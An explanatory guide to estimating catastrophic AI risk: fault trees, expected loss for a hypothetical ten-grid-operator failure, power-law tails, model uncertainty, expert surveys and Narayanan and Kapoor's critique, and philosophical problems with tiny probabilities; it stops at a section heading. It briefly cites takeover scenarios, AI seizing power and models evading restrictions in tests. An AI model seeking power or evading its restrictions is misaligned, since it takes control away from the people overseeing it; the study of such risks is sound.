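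Real dependence is usually partial, as when the failure of three operators makes the other seven more likely to fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists two tools for modeling partial dependence. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of causes that gives each event's probability for every combination of the events that lead to it. A *copula* is a mathematical function that describes how quantities vary together. The choice of copula matters for catastrophes because the most familiar kind, the Gaussian, models even strongly correlated quantities as almost independent at their extremes.

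### Attach losses and add them up

A joint failure might kill few people. Most blackouts end within hours or days. Even long ones, such as the one that left much of Puerto Rico without power for months after Hurricane Maria in 2017, have killed far fewer than a million people. The example assumes that in 1% of joint failures, emergency stocks run out, repairs fail and ten million people die.

| Outcome of a joint failure | Share of joint failures | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
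|---|---|---|---|
| Power returns within days | 90% | 100 | 0.09 |
| Power returns within weeks | 9% | 10,000 | 0.9 |
| Repair breaks down | 1% | 10 million | 100 |

The last column is the 0.1% probability of a joint failure multiplied by the share and the deaths. The total is about 101 deaths a year, and 99% of it comes from the rarest outcome. The 1% share in that row therefore deserves more scrutiny than anything else in the table. It also has the least evidence behind it, so a careful analyst would draw a separate tree for it.

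An expected loss of 100 deaths a year is a long-run average. The catastrophe would happen about once in 100,000 years, and the chance of it happening in the next 30 is about 0.03%. Deciding whether such a risk deserves the same effort as an ordinary hazard that reliably kills 100 people a year requires a value judgment in addition to this arithmetic.

Only part of the expected loss is due to AI. Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline, the risk that would exist without AI, and then how much AI adds. The same calculation for the old software gives an expected loss of 40 deaths a year, so the AI model accounts for 60 of the 100. They note that the step works differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because these have no baseline. A fair comparison with those scenarios would therefore use 60 deaths a year, not 100.

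Multiplying probability by harm can also lead people to overlook the worst outcomes. Gasiola and colleagues note that a regulator who looks only at the result of this multiplication could class an extreme but improbable harm as minimal. They argue that the AI Act implies a *severity-first* approach, which means assessing how bad a harm could be before how likely it is. This can also save effort, since estimating probabilities takes a lot of work. Analysts can use severity to choose which scenarios get a fault tree, then use expected loss to help rank them.

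### Use ranges, and average them correctly

A single figure can hide how little an analyst knows. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed research on bias in hiring software and found that 75% of the time, researchers reported results without any estimate of variability. Two systems with the same average result can carry very different risks, because the one whose results vary more may cross a harmful threshold more often. Wilson and colleagues suggest giving a range, such as 25% to 50% instead of 40%, and saying whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. In the grid example, the supplier's release records might provide strong evidence about faulty updates, while the evidence on mass deaths would be weak.

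Ranges also change the expected loss. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and a plausible range for each input, then run a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times.

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of each of the following: that the yearly probability of a joint failure is between 0.01% and 1%, that between 0.1% and 10% of joint failures become catastrophes, and that a catastrophe kills between 3 million and 30 million people. If the inputs are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the middle estimate is about 100 deaths a year, and the 90% range runs from about 3 to about 3,000. But the average is roughly 900, because the high values pull it up much more than the low values pull it down. Expected loss is an average, so multiplying the three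 middle estimates would give an answer about nine times too low.

According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, the most complete way to present such results is a family of curves showing the probability of each level of harm and the assessors' confidence in that probability. Few decision-makers will want to read these curves, but assessors can give a middle estimate, an average and a range in one sentence.

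### Heavy tails

Three outcomes are too few to describe a loss that could be anything from a thousand deaths to a hundred million. For such losses, analysts often use a *power law*, in which the chance that a loss exceeds some size is inversely proportional to that size raised to a fixed exponent. With an exponent of 1, losses at least ten times as large are a tenth as common. Each tenfold range of losses then adds the same amount to the expected loss, because the larger harm offsets the lower probability. The highest range contributes the most if the exponent is below 1, and the lowest does if it is above 1.

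The table below applies this to the ten operators and gives expected deaths per year. It assumes that joint failures have a 0.1% probability per year and kill at least 1,000 people each, and it excludes failures that kill more than 100 million.

| Deaths in one event | Exponent 2 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
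| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.018 | 2.3 | 22 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.002 | 2.3 | 68 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 0.0002 | 2.3 | 216 |
| Total | 2.0 | 11.5 | 315 |

With an exponent of 0.5, 1% of joint failures kill at least ten million people, as in the simpler calculation. The expected loss is three times as high, partly because some of these events kill far more than ten million and partly because the table also includes events that kill slightly fewer.

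The largest loss the analyst considers possible can matter as much as any probability. Raising this limit from 100 million deaths to 400 million, the region's whole population, adds only 1.4 expected deaths a year if the exponent is 1, but adds 316 and doubles the total if the exponent is 0.5. With no limit, the expected loss would be infinite for any exponent of 1 or lower. The number of people alive is a natural limit, but an analyst who relies on it should say so, because the answer may then depend mainly on a scenario in which nearly everyone dies.

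Exponents this low occur in real data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, fitted power laws to many kinds of records. In the terms used here, their exponents were about 1.3 for American blackouts, by number of customers affected, and about 0.7 for wars, by deaths relative to population. These figures suggest that the extremes matter more if a failure can lead to war than if it remains a blackout, though neither figure measures how deadly an AI-related blackout would be.

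Heavy tails also make past experience misleading. If 1% of joint failures kill ten million people, a record of 20 joint failures has about an 82% chance of including none of that size. The average loss in such a record would be far below the true expected loss, and the data would not reveal the error.

### Allow for a mistaken argument

*Model uncertainty*, the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself wrong, matters most when the estimate is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They correct for this with a standard rule of probability:

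P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand (10⁻³) chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻³. The first term of the sum is almost exactly 10⁻⁹, and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

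The correction is even larger for the ten operators. Suppose an engineer assumes that failures are independent and reports a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If there is a 1% chance that the engineer has overlooked a shared cause, and the probability of a joint failure would then be 0.1%, the corrected figure is 10⁻⁵, almost all of which comes from the possible oversight. By contrast, a 10% chance of a flaw that would double the true figure raises an estimate of 0.1% only to 0.11%.

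A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical research suggesting that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study found errors, mostly from rounding and copying, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

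Ord and colleagues divide flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old had a flaw in its theory, because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The engineer's mistake about the ten operators is also a flaw in the model, because the arithmetic is correct but leaves out the shared supplier. A mistyped figure in a spreadsheet would be a flaw in the calculation.

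The main example is the safety of particle colliders. One influential study estimated that an American collider had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. For a later European collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole would cause disaster, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

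The American study mistakenly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the study's conclusion was still right.

The formula's weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the one-in-a-billion example, changing that probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ lowers the answer from one in a million to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. A reasonable starting point is whatever one would have believed without the argument, given how often similar things have gone wrong. That record is long for blackouts but doesn't exist for the destruction of the planet. The formula therefore gives good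 reason to reject an estimate of 10⁻²⁰, but it can't reliably tell us which number should replace it.

Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty could mean the true risk is lower than reported, but an estimate already close to zero has much more room to rise than to fall. They also recommend seeking a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million. Like the ten operators, though, the arguments may not be independent, because two teams that use the same data, or ask the same AI model to check their work, can share a mistake.

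### Missing data and missing scenarios

A catastrophe that has never happened has a historical frequency of zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company could use that zero as its probability estimate, which would give the company a reason to collect as little data as possible. But the sixteen-year record of contained failures only rules out yearly probabilities of catastrophe above about 17% with 95% confidence, and that limit is far higher than any serious estimate.

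Fault trees include only the causes that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for finding more. One group writes a detailed story about a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost on average, and multiplying the two gives the expected loss. Because the groups are separate, the people who invent a vivid disaster do not also decide how likely it is. The groups then repeat the process with a new story. The routine is modelled on an exercise in which the American government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in the centre of Atlanta, although no such attack had ever happened.

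Carpenter and colleagues calculate how much an analyst who skips this work underestimates the expected loss. If the analyst has a 20% chance of noticing the shared AI model unprompted, the estimate is too low on average by 80% of the expected loss from that cause. For the ten operators, that is about 80 deaths a year.

The proposal's mathematics holds only if the underwriters' errors average out to zero, but without real events to compare against, nobody would notice if their estimates were consistently too high or too low. The average loss must also be finite, which is false for a power law with an exponent of 1 or lower unless the analyst sets a limit. Detailed stories can also make estimates too high or too low. A bomb on a particular street corner at eleven in the morning is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in some city, yet the specific story may feel more believable. Underwriters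 would need to price the whole class of events that each story represents and make sure that no two stories cover the same class.

### Common errors

Most mistakes leave some trace in the finished estimate.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Vague event | Two careful people give very different figures, and both are right |
| Mixed periods | A yearly probability appears beside one for 2050 or for the century |
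| Assumed independence | Every extra backup cuts the probability by the same factor |
| Steps estimated in isolation | The figure for a late step would be the same if the earlier steps had not happened |
| Too many steps | The probability falls whenever someone splits a step in two |
| Zero from missing data | The risk disappears when the analyst collects less information |
| No baseline | The figure would be the same if the operators used ordinary software |
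| Middle guesses only | The result has no range, and nobody can say whether it is an average |
| Arbitrary limit on losses | Raising the largest loss considered changes the total several times over |
| Too much faith in the argument | The probability is far below the error rate of good scientific work |
| Double counting | The same scenario contributes to two totals |

Changing one input at a time is a quick way to find which inputs need more work. For the ten operators, halving either the chance of a faulty update or the chance that staff fail to run the grids by hand halves the expected loss. Changing the exponent of the power law from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the loss by 27. An analyst would therefore learn more by studying how long hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries could last without power than by refining the estimated chance of a faulty update.

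## Use expert forecasts with care

When no records exist for a step in a calculation, analysts often ask experts to estimate it. Several groups have asked experts directly how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the answers range from 0.01% to 62%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the event being forecast, the deadline and the people who answered.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran the most detailed exercise, surveying 272 experts from 37 countries and publishing the results in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

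The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, over the five years to late 2030. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, once for each of two scenarios. In *business as usual*, organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, while in *pragmatic mitigations* they make cost-effective efforts to address them. The highest level of harm, catastrophic, began at one million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm.

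Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 stayed at 5% or more. The description of the mitigations was deliberately brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

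The ranking is less certain than it looks. Dangerous capabilities ranked first at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), but that interval overlaps with the one for competition between AI developers or states, at 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%). These intervals reflect only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

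Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one of these catastrophes will happen, and they warn readers not to infer it. If 18 unrelated risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But these risks overlap, since an AI-assisted bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If they overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the largest single figure.

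### Which of the 24 risks need AI objectives?

Saeri and colleagues grouped the risks by subject, not by whether they depend on AI agency. The definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* make it possible to sort them by agency too, but the researchers did not make or endorse this sorting, and other people might classify some risks differently.

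Only one risk, AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, mainly concerns AI objectives. Five more could lead to catastrophe with or without such objectives: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, governance failure, lack of transparency, and interactions among several AI systems. For example, competition could push a company to release a system that seeks power or one that is merely unreliable. Another 17 risks could reach the threshold without any AI objectives. The last risk is harm to AI systems themselves, which the severity scale did not cover.

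| Risk | Needs AI objectives? | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | Mostly | About 17% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Sometimes | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Sometimes | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | Sometimes | 14% | 5–10% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | No | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | No | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | No | 17% | 12% |
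| False information | No | 12.8% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | No | At least 10% | 11% |

The first figure for environmental harm and the second for false information come from *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land. The other figures come directly from Saeri and colleagues or from simple arithmetic on their numbers.

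In this table, the experts rated several risks that don't involve AI having its own goals as about as likely to pass the threshold as the risk that does. But the top level of harm has no ceiling, so it includes both a $100 billion loss and human extinction. Two risks could each have a 17% chance of reaching that level while one had thousands of times the expected loss of the other. The study therefore gives some reason to take non-agentic risks seriously, but it can't show that they deserve as much weight as goal-directed AI.

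### Why the probabilities are so high

A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. The US Bureau of Reclamation treats a yearly chance of dam failure above about one in 10,000 as a reason to reduce the risk. The experts' figures are therefore far larger than the tiny probabilities that make expected-loss reasoning controversial, but they are for events far less severe than extinction.

One hundred billion dollars is less than 0.1% of what the world economy produces in a year, and the losses don't have to come from one event. Some of the experts' written comments treat $20 billion a year as catastrophic, which makes sense if the writer was adding up five years of losses from many separate incidents. According to one comment, losses from AI-assisted scams already exceed that level. Another expert pointed out that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers who earned $100,000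 each would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

If enough ordinary fraud counts as a catastrophe, the study's catastrophic category already includes some everyday harms. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to compare catastrophes with everyday harms.

A risk could also qualify through any of ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore covers other harms besides a million deaths, and the chance of a million deaths could be far lower.

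The format of the question may have raised the figures further. Someone who had no idea what would happen, and split the 100 points evenly among the five levels, would give catastrophe 20%. Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people lean towards an even split when they divide probability among categories chosen by someone else. Averages can also be misleading. If 80 experts said 5% and 20 said 85%, the average would be 21%, although four-fifths of the group thought catastrophe unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

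Finally, the experts chose their own fields and rated only the risks within them. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, with the fewest rating environmental harm. People often work on a problem because they think it is serious, so each risk may have had unusually worried judges. The study used this design because specialists know more about their subject. But the order changed when all 272 experts could choose up to three risks from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among their concerns, although it was 20th by severity.

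The study compares its results with those from forecasting platforms and finds them broadly consistent, to within a factor of ten. This is a loose test because an estimate of 10% would count as consistent with any forecast from 1% to 100%.

### Other forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For several months, AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The table compares their median answers with those of the Delphi study and the institute's 2026 expert panel.

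| Forecast | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | One million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, for each risk | 2030 | 10–21.5% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Tournament, AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.35% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.01% |
| Tournament, AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
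| Tournament, superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2026 panel | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| 2026 panel | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2050 | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid |

The Delphi experts and the tournament's AI experts may disagree less than they appear to in the table. The tournament's threshold, 10% of humanity, is about 800 million deaths, or 800 times the Delphi study's threshold of one million. If AI catastrophes had the same heavy-tailed distribution as wars, events that large would be about 100 times rarer than events that kill at least a million people. A 20% chance of the smaller event would imply a 0.2% chance of the larger one, which is close to the AI experts' 0.35%. The difference in thresholds can't explain the superforecasters' much lower figure.

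None of these forecasts separates catastrophes that need AI objectives from those that don't. A survey from August 2020 came closer. Its organisers asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely various causes were. Seventy-five replied, and the median respondent put a combined 50% on three scenarios involving misaligned AI: a single hostile system takes over, many systems seek influence until people lose control, or AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The other options were a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

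The 50% is a share of the risk, so for someone who thinks an AI existential catastrophe has a 4% chance of happening, it amounts to 2%. An analyst can't assign all of the other half to non-agentic AI, because "anything else" could include scenarios with AI objectives. The respondents also disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, and the median self-rated confidence was two on a scale from zero to six. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it came before ChatGPT and most of today's AI agents, but it does show that even specialists in AI safety did not think misaligned machines accounted for all of the risk.

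### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on such estimates. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes the public an explanation, and that a percentage doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasting as research or to companies that use forecasts privately.

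One way to justify a probability is to look at how often similar events have happened. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Extinction caused by AI has no reference class, because we can learn almost nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

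Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory connects progress in AI with extinction.

Forecasters are left with their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and few participants changed their minds even after months of discussing the question.

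### The two forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions whether they exaggerate the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event whose true probability is one in a million.

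F is clearly better, but it takes a very long time to prove it. The calculation for the logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, goes as follows:

1. Call G's minimum ε, so ε = 0.01. G is wrong only about events with a true probability below ε, which are 1% of the total.
2. On those events, F's average advantage is about ε/4, or 0.0025 points.
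3. Averaged over all events, the advantage is ε × ε/4 = ε²/4, or 0.000025 points.
4. Chance has a much larger effect on the scores, which have a variance of about 0.1. After N events, the typical error in a forecaster's average score is √(0.1/N).
5. For that error to shrink to the size of F's advantage, N must be about 160 million.

Another common measure, the Brier score, uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome. F's average advantage is then only about ε³/3, and N rises to roughly a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration from a track record.

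The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how the test is designed. F and G predict different events, so luck affects each separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Only the thousand or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter, so a test could leave out the rest.

A larger exaggeration is easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If the 1% had been correct, that result would have had only about a 5% chance. Scoring can therefore expose people who greatly overestimate rare events if someone can collect a few hundred comparable events and wait for the outcomes, but nobody can do this for human extinction.

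Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who fear AI may be more likely to study it or to take up forecasting, and their colleagues then reinforce the fear. This is plausible, and it applies to the Delphi study too.

Their argument about incentives is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, whereas exaggerating a small risk lowers the score only slightly. They infer that uncertain forecasters should report the higher end of their range. But as a note to their essay explains, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of their range. That average may be well above the median, but it is the right figure for calculating expected loss.

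### How far the critique reaches

One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI development. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make matters worse. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is small. The principle also gives little reason to oppose measures that restrict almost nobody, such as releasing software updates in stages. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would be useful whether the risk turned out to be high or negligible.

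The forecasts also lack a clear baseline. Climate scientists can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions, and then measure policies against it. AI has no clear equivalent, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product. In the Delphi study's business-as-usual scenario, each expert therefore had to decide how much of that work to count.

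Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who uses these numbers should trust forecasting experts more than AI experts, but the record on AI does not clearly support this. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the subject experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. In the virus-laboratory trial, by contrast, forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with chatbots would succeed. Neither result is much evidence about extinction, but together they are a reason not to defer automatically to either group.

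The critique is much weaker for the early steps of an infrastructure failure. Faulty updates, cloud outages and blackouts happen often enough for people to count them. Forecasters could estimate the chance that each of several hundred software suppliers will release a seriously faulty update next year, and anyone could check the results a year later.

As with asteroids, records of many small blackouts give some idea of how often large ones should occur. But no tested theory predicts how long a blackout must last before repair breaks down and a million people die. AI is also changing power grids and the software that runs them, so past frequencies may not hold. In the example of the ten grid operators, records could support the estimate of how likely a supplier is to release a faulty update, but they offer little support for the assumption that repair breaks down in 1% of joint failures. Nearly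 all of the expected loss comes from that assumption.

Non-agentic risks are not always easier to estimate than agentic ones. Saeri and colleagues note that cybercrime has precedents that can anchor a forecast, whereas power centralisation, like misaligned AI, has no historical base rate. A permanent dictatorship would not require an AI with its own objectives, but its probability is about as hard to estimate as that of an AI seizing power. Conversely, some early signs of agentic risk can be counted, such as how often a model evades its restrictions in tests.

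Analysts can use forecasters for steps whose outcomes will soon be known, giving more weight to forecasters with better scores. Where forecasts can't be scored, analysts can try several values and see whether the decision changes. For example, if repair broke down in 0.1%, 1% or 10% of joint grid failures, the expected loss would be about 11, 101 or 1,000 deaths a year. If a safeguard is worth its cost even at 11 deaths a year, analysts don't need to settle which expert is right, but if it is worthwhile only at 1,000, they need better evidence than an average of expert opinions.

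## Decide how far to follow expected value when probabilities are tiny

A grid disaster that kills ten million people once in 100,000 years has the same expected loss as a hazard that kills 100 people every year. Treating such risks as equal becomes harder to accept as the probability shrinks and the possible loss grows, until minimizing expected loss would require choices that almost nobody would make.

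### The argument and its premises

The argument for following expected value is that a tiny chance of a vast loss can deserve more effort than a likely but limited one. It has four premises:

1. Harm has no ceiling, so enough extra deaths can always make an outcome many times worse.
2. The right weight for a possible harm is its size times its probability, however small the probability.
3. As losses get larger, their probability doesn't fall fast enough to cancel the increase.
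4. Someone can lower the probability by enough to justify the cost.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, separates the idea about value from the idea about decisions, since a person can reject either one. He also shows that small probabilities often deserve attention. In his example, Kayla has a slight cough and skips her mother's birthday party because she might give her grandfather Covid. She has probably disappointed her mother for nothing, but her choice is still sensible.

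The same reasoning can also favor efforts that would almost certainly achieve nothing. Russell cites an argument by Nick Bostrom that our part of the universe could one day support 10²³ people. If so, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one part in 10²⁴ could be better than saving 100,000 lives directly.

One reason to accept the second premise is that gains and losses tend to average out over many decisions. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider a long series of choices as a whole, all but the most risk-averse would want to take the option with the highest expected value every time. This argument is persuasive for a health ministry that faces thousands of separate small risks. But Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the argument depends on which gambles come up. A disaster expected once in 100,000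 years won't average out within any government's lifetime, and extinction would end the series of choices.

The first premise matters less if we count only people alive now. There are about eight billion of them, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone has an expected loss of 0.008 deaths. Probabilities that small can dominate a decision only if we count enormous numbers of future people, which an argument about a million deaths doesn't require.

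### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, worth about one happy day to Pascal. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger can and will do this. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days, and the wallet is worth only about one, so Pascal hands it over.

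Pascal reasons better earlier in the conversation, when he gives a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger would come back with ten times the money, but a much lower chance that he would come back with 2,000 times as much. If Pascal's confidence always fell faster than the promise grew, no promise would be large enough to persuade him. His mistake is to assign one fixed probability to the mugger keeping any promise, "however extravagantly generous". An analyst makes the same mistake by raising the death toll in a scenario from ten million to eight billion without lowering the probability.

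This reply doesn't cover every case, because well-founded probabilities may not fall so quickly. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it. Most non-agentic AI risks are less like the mugging, because outages, blackouts and pandemics give some evidence about how a catastrophe would start. A scenario is most like the mugging when the size of the loss is the only reason to take it seriously.

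### Fifty thousand good deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem also arises for theories other than expected value. In the paper's example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%.

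| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks worth taking on its own, but anyone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features.

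*Recklessness* means giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one. A reckless person takes all 50,000 trades. If infinite rewards are possible, then under weak assumptions a reckless person must also prefer any chance of one to any finite good. Recklessness also causes trouble in the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each flip. Because the expected prize is infinite, a reckless player would want to swap whatever finite prize they won for another round, even though that round would be no better than the one they had just played.

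*Timidity* means refusing, at some point, to accept a slightly lower probability of a gain in exchange for a larger one, however large. A timid person eventually stops trading tickets, even if the next one offers a trillion times as much. The usual justification is that value has an upper limit, so more happy years eventually add almost nothing. But then the value of helping people today depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. If enough people had lived wonderful lives in a distant galaxy, ending poverty on Earth would add almost no value.

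For catastrophes, timidity would mean that additional deaths count for less and less. If ten million deaths were already close enough to the limit, a timid planner would prefer a 1% chance of eight billion deaths to a 1.01% chance of ten million. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses especially implausible.

*Non-transitivity* means that each deal in a series can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Someone who also prefers the first deal to the last can pay a little for each swap and end up back where they started. Kosonen discusses several such "money pumps", and philosophers often treat being open to them as a sign of irrationality. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option for others to explore.

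Few decisions about AI require choosing among the three. If the good at stake is the lives of people now alive, it can't increase tenfold again after about ten trades, and the probability is still 99% at that point. The paradox matters in practice only when someone counts the value of a very long or populous future.

### Does consistency require recklessness?

Beckstead and Thomas also give an argument that would favour recklessness (Russell calls it *fanaticism*). It relies on *separability*, the principle that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on lives in a distant galaxy that neither option affects. Separability implies recklessness when combined with the modest claim that a much higher chance of saving many more lives is better.

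Russell replies that separability leads to a contradiction. He compares three lotteries that create happy lives. In lottery W, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the result is two lives if that happens on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but always give one life fewer, so W is clearly better than either. An extra coin determines how the results of X and Y line up:

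| Lottery | Extra coin heads; first head on flip 1, 2, 3 | Extra coin tails; first head on flip 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 |
| X | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 7, 15 |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 | 1, 1, 1 |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |

By separability, W here plus a copy of W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here plus Y there. But both combinations produce the same number of lives in every case, so neither can be better.

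Restricted versions of separability avoid the contradiction and, with stronger supporting assumptions, still lead to fanaticism. Russell says he doesn't know which side is right about fanaticism, so nobody can claim that consistency alone obliges a government to follow expected value down to probabilities as small as one in 10²⁴.

### Ignoring small probabilities

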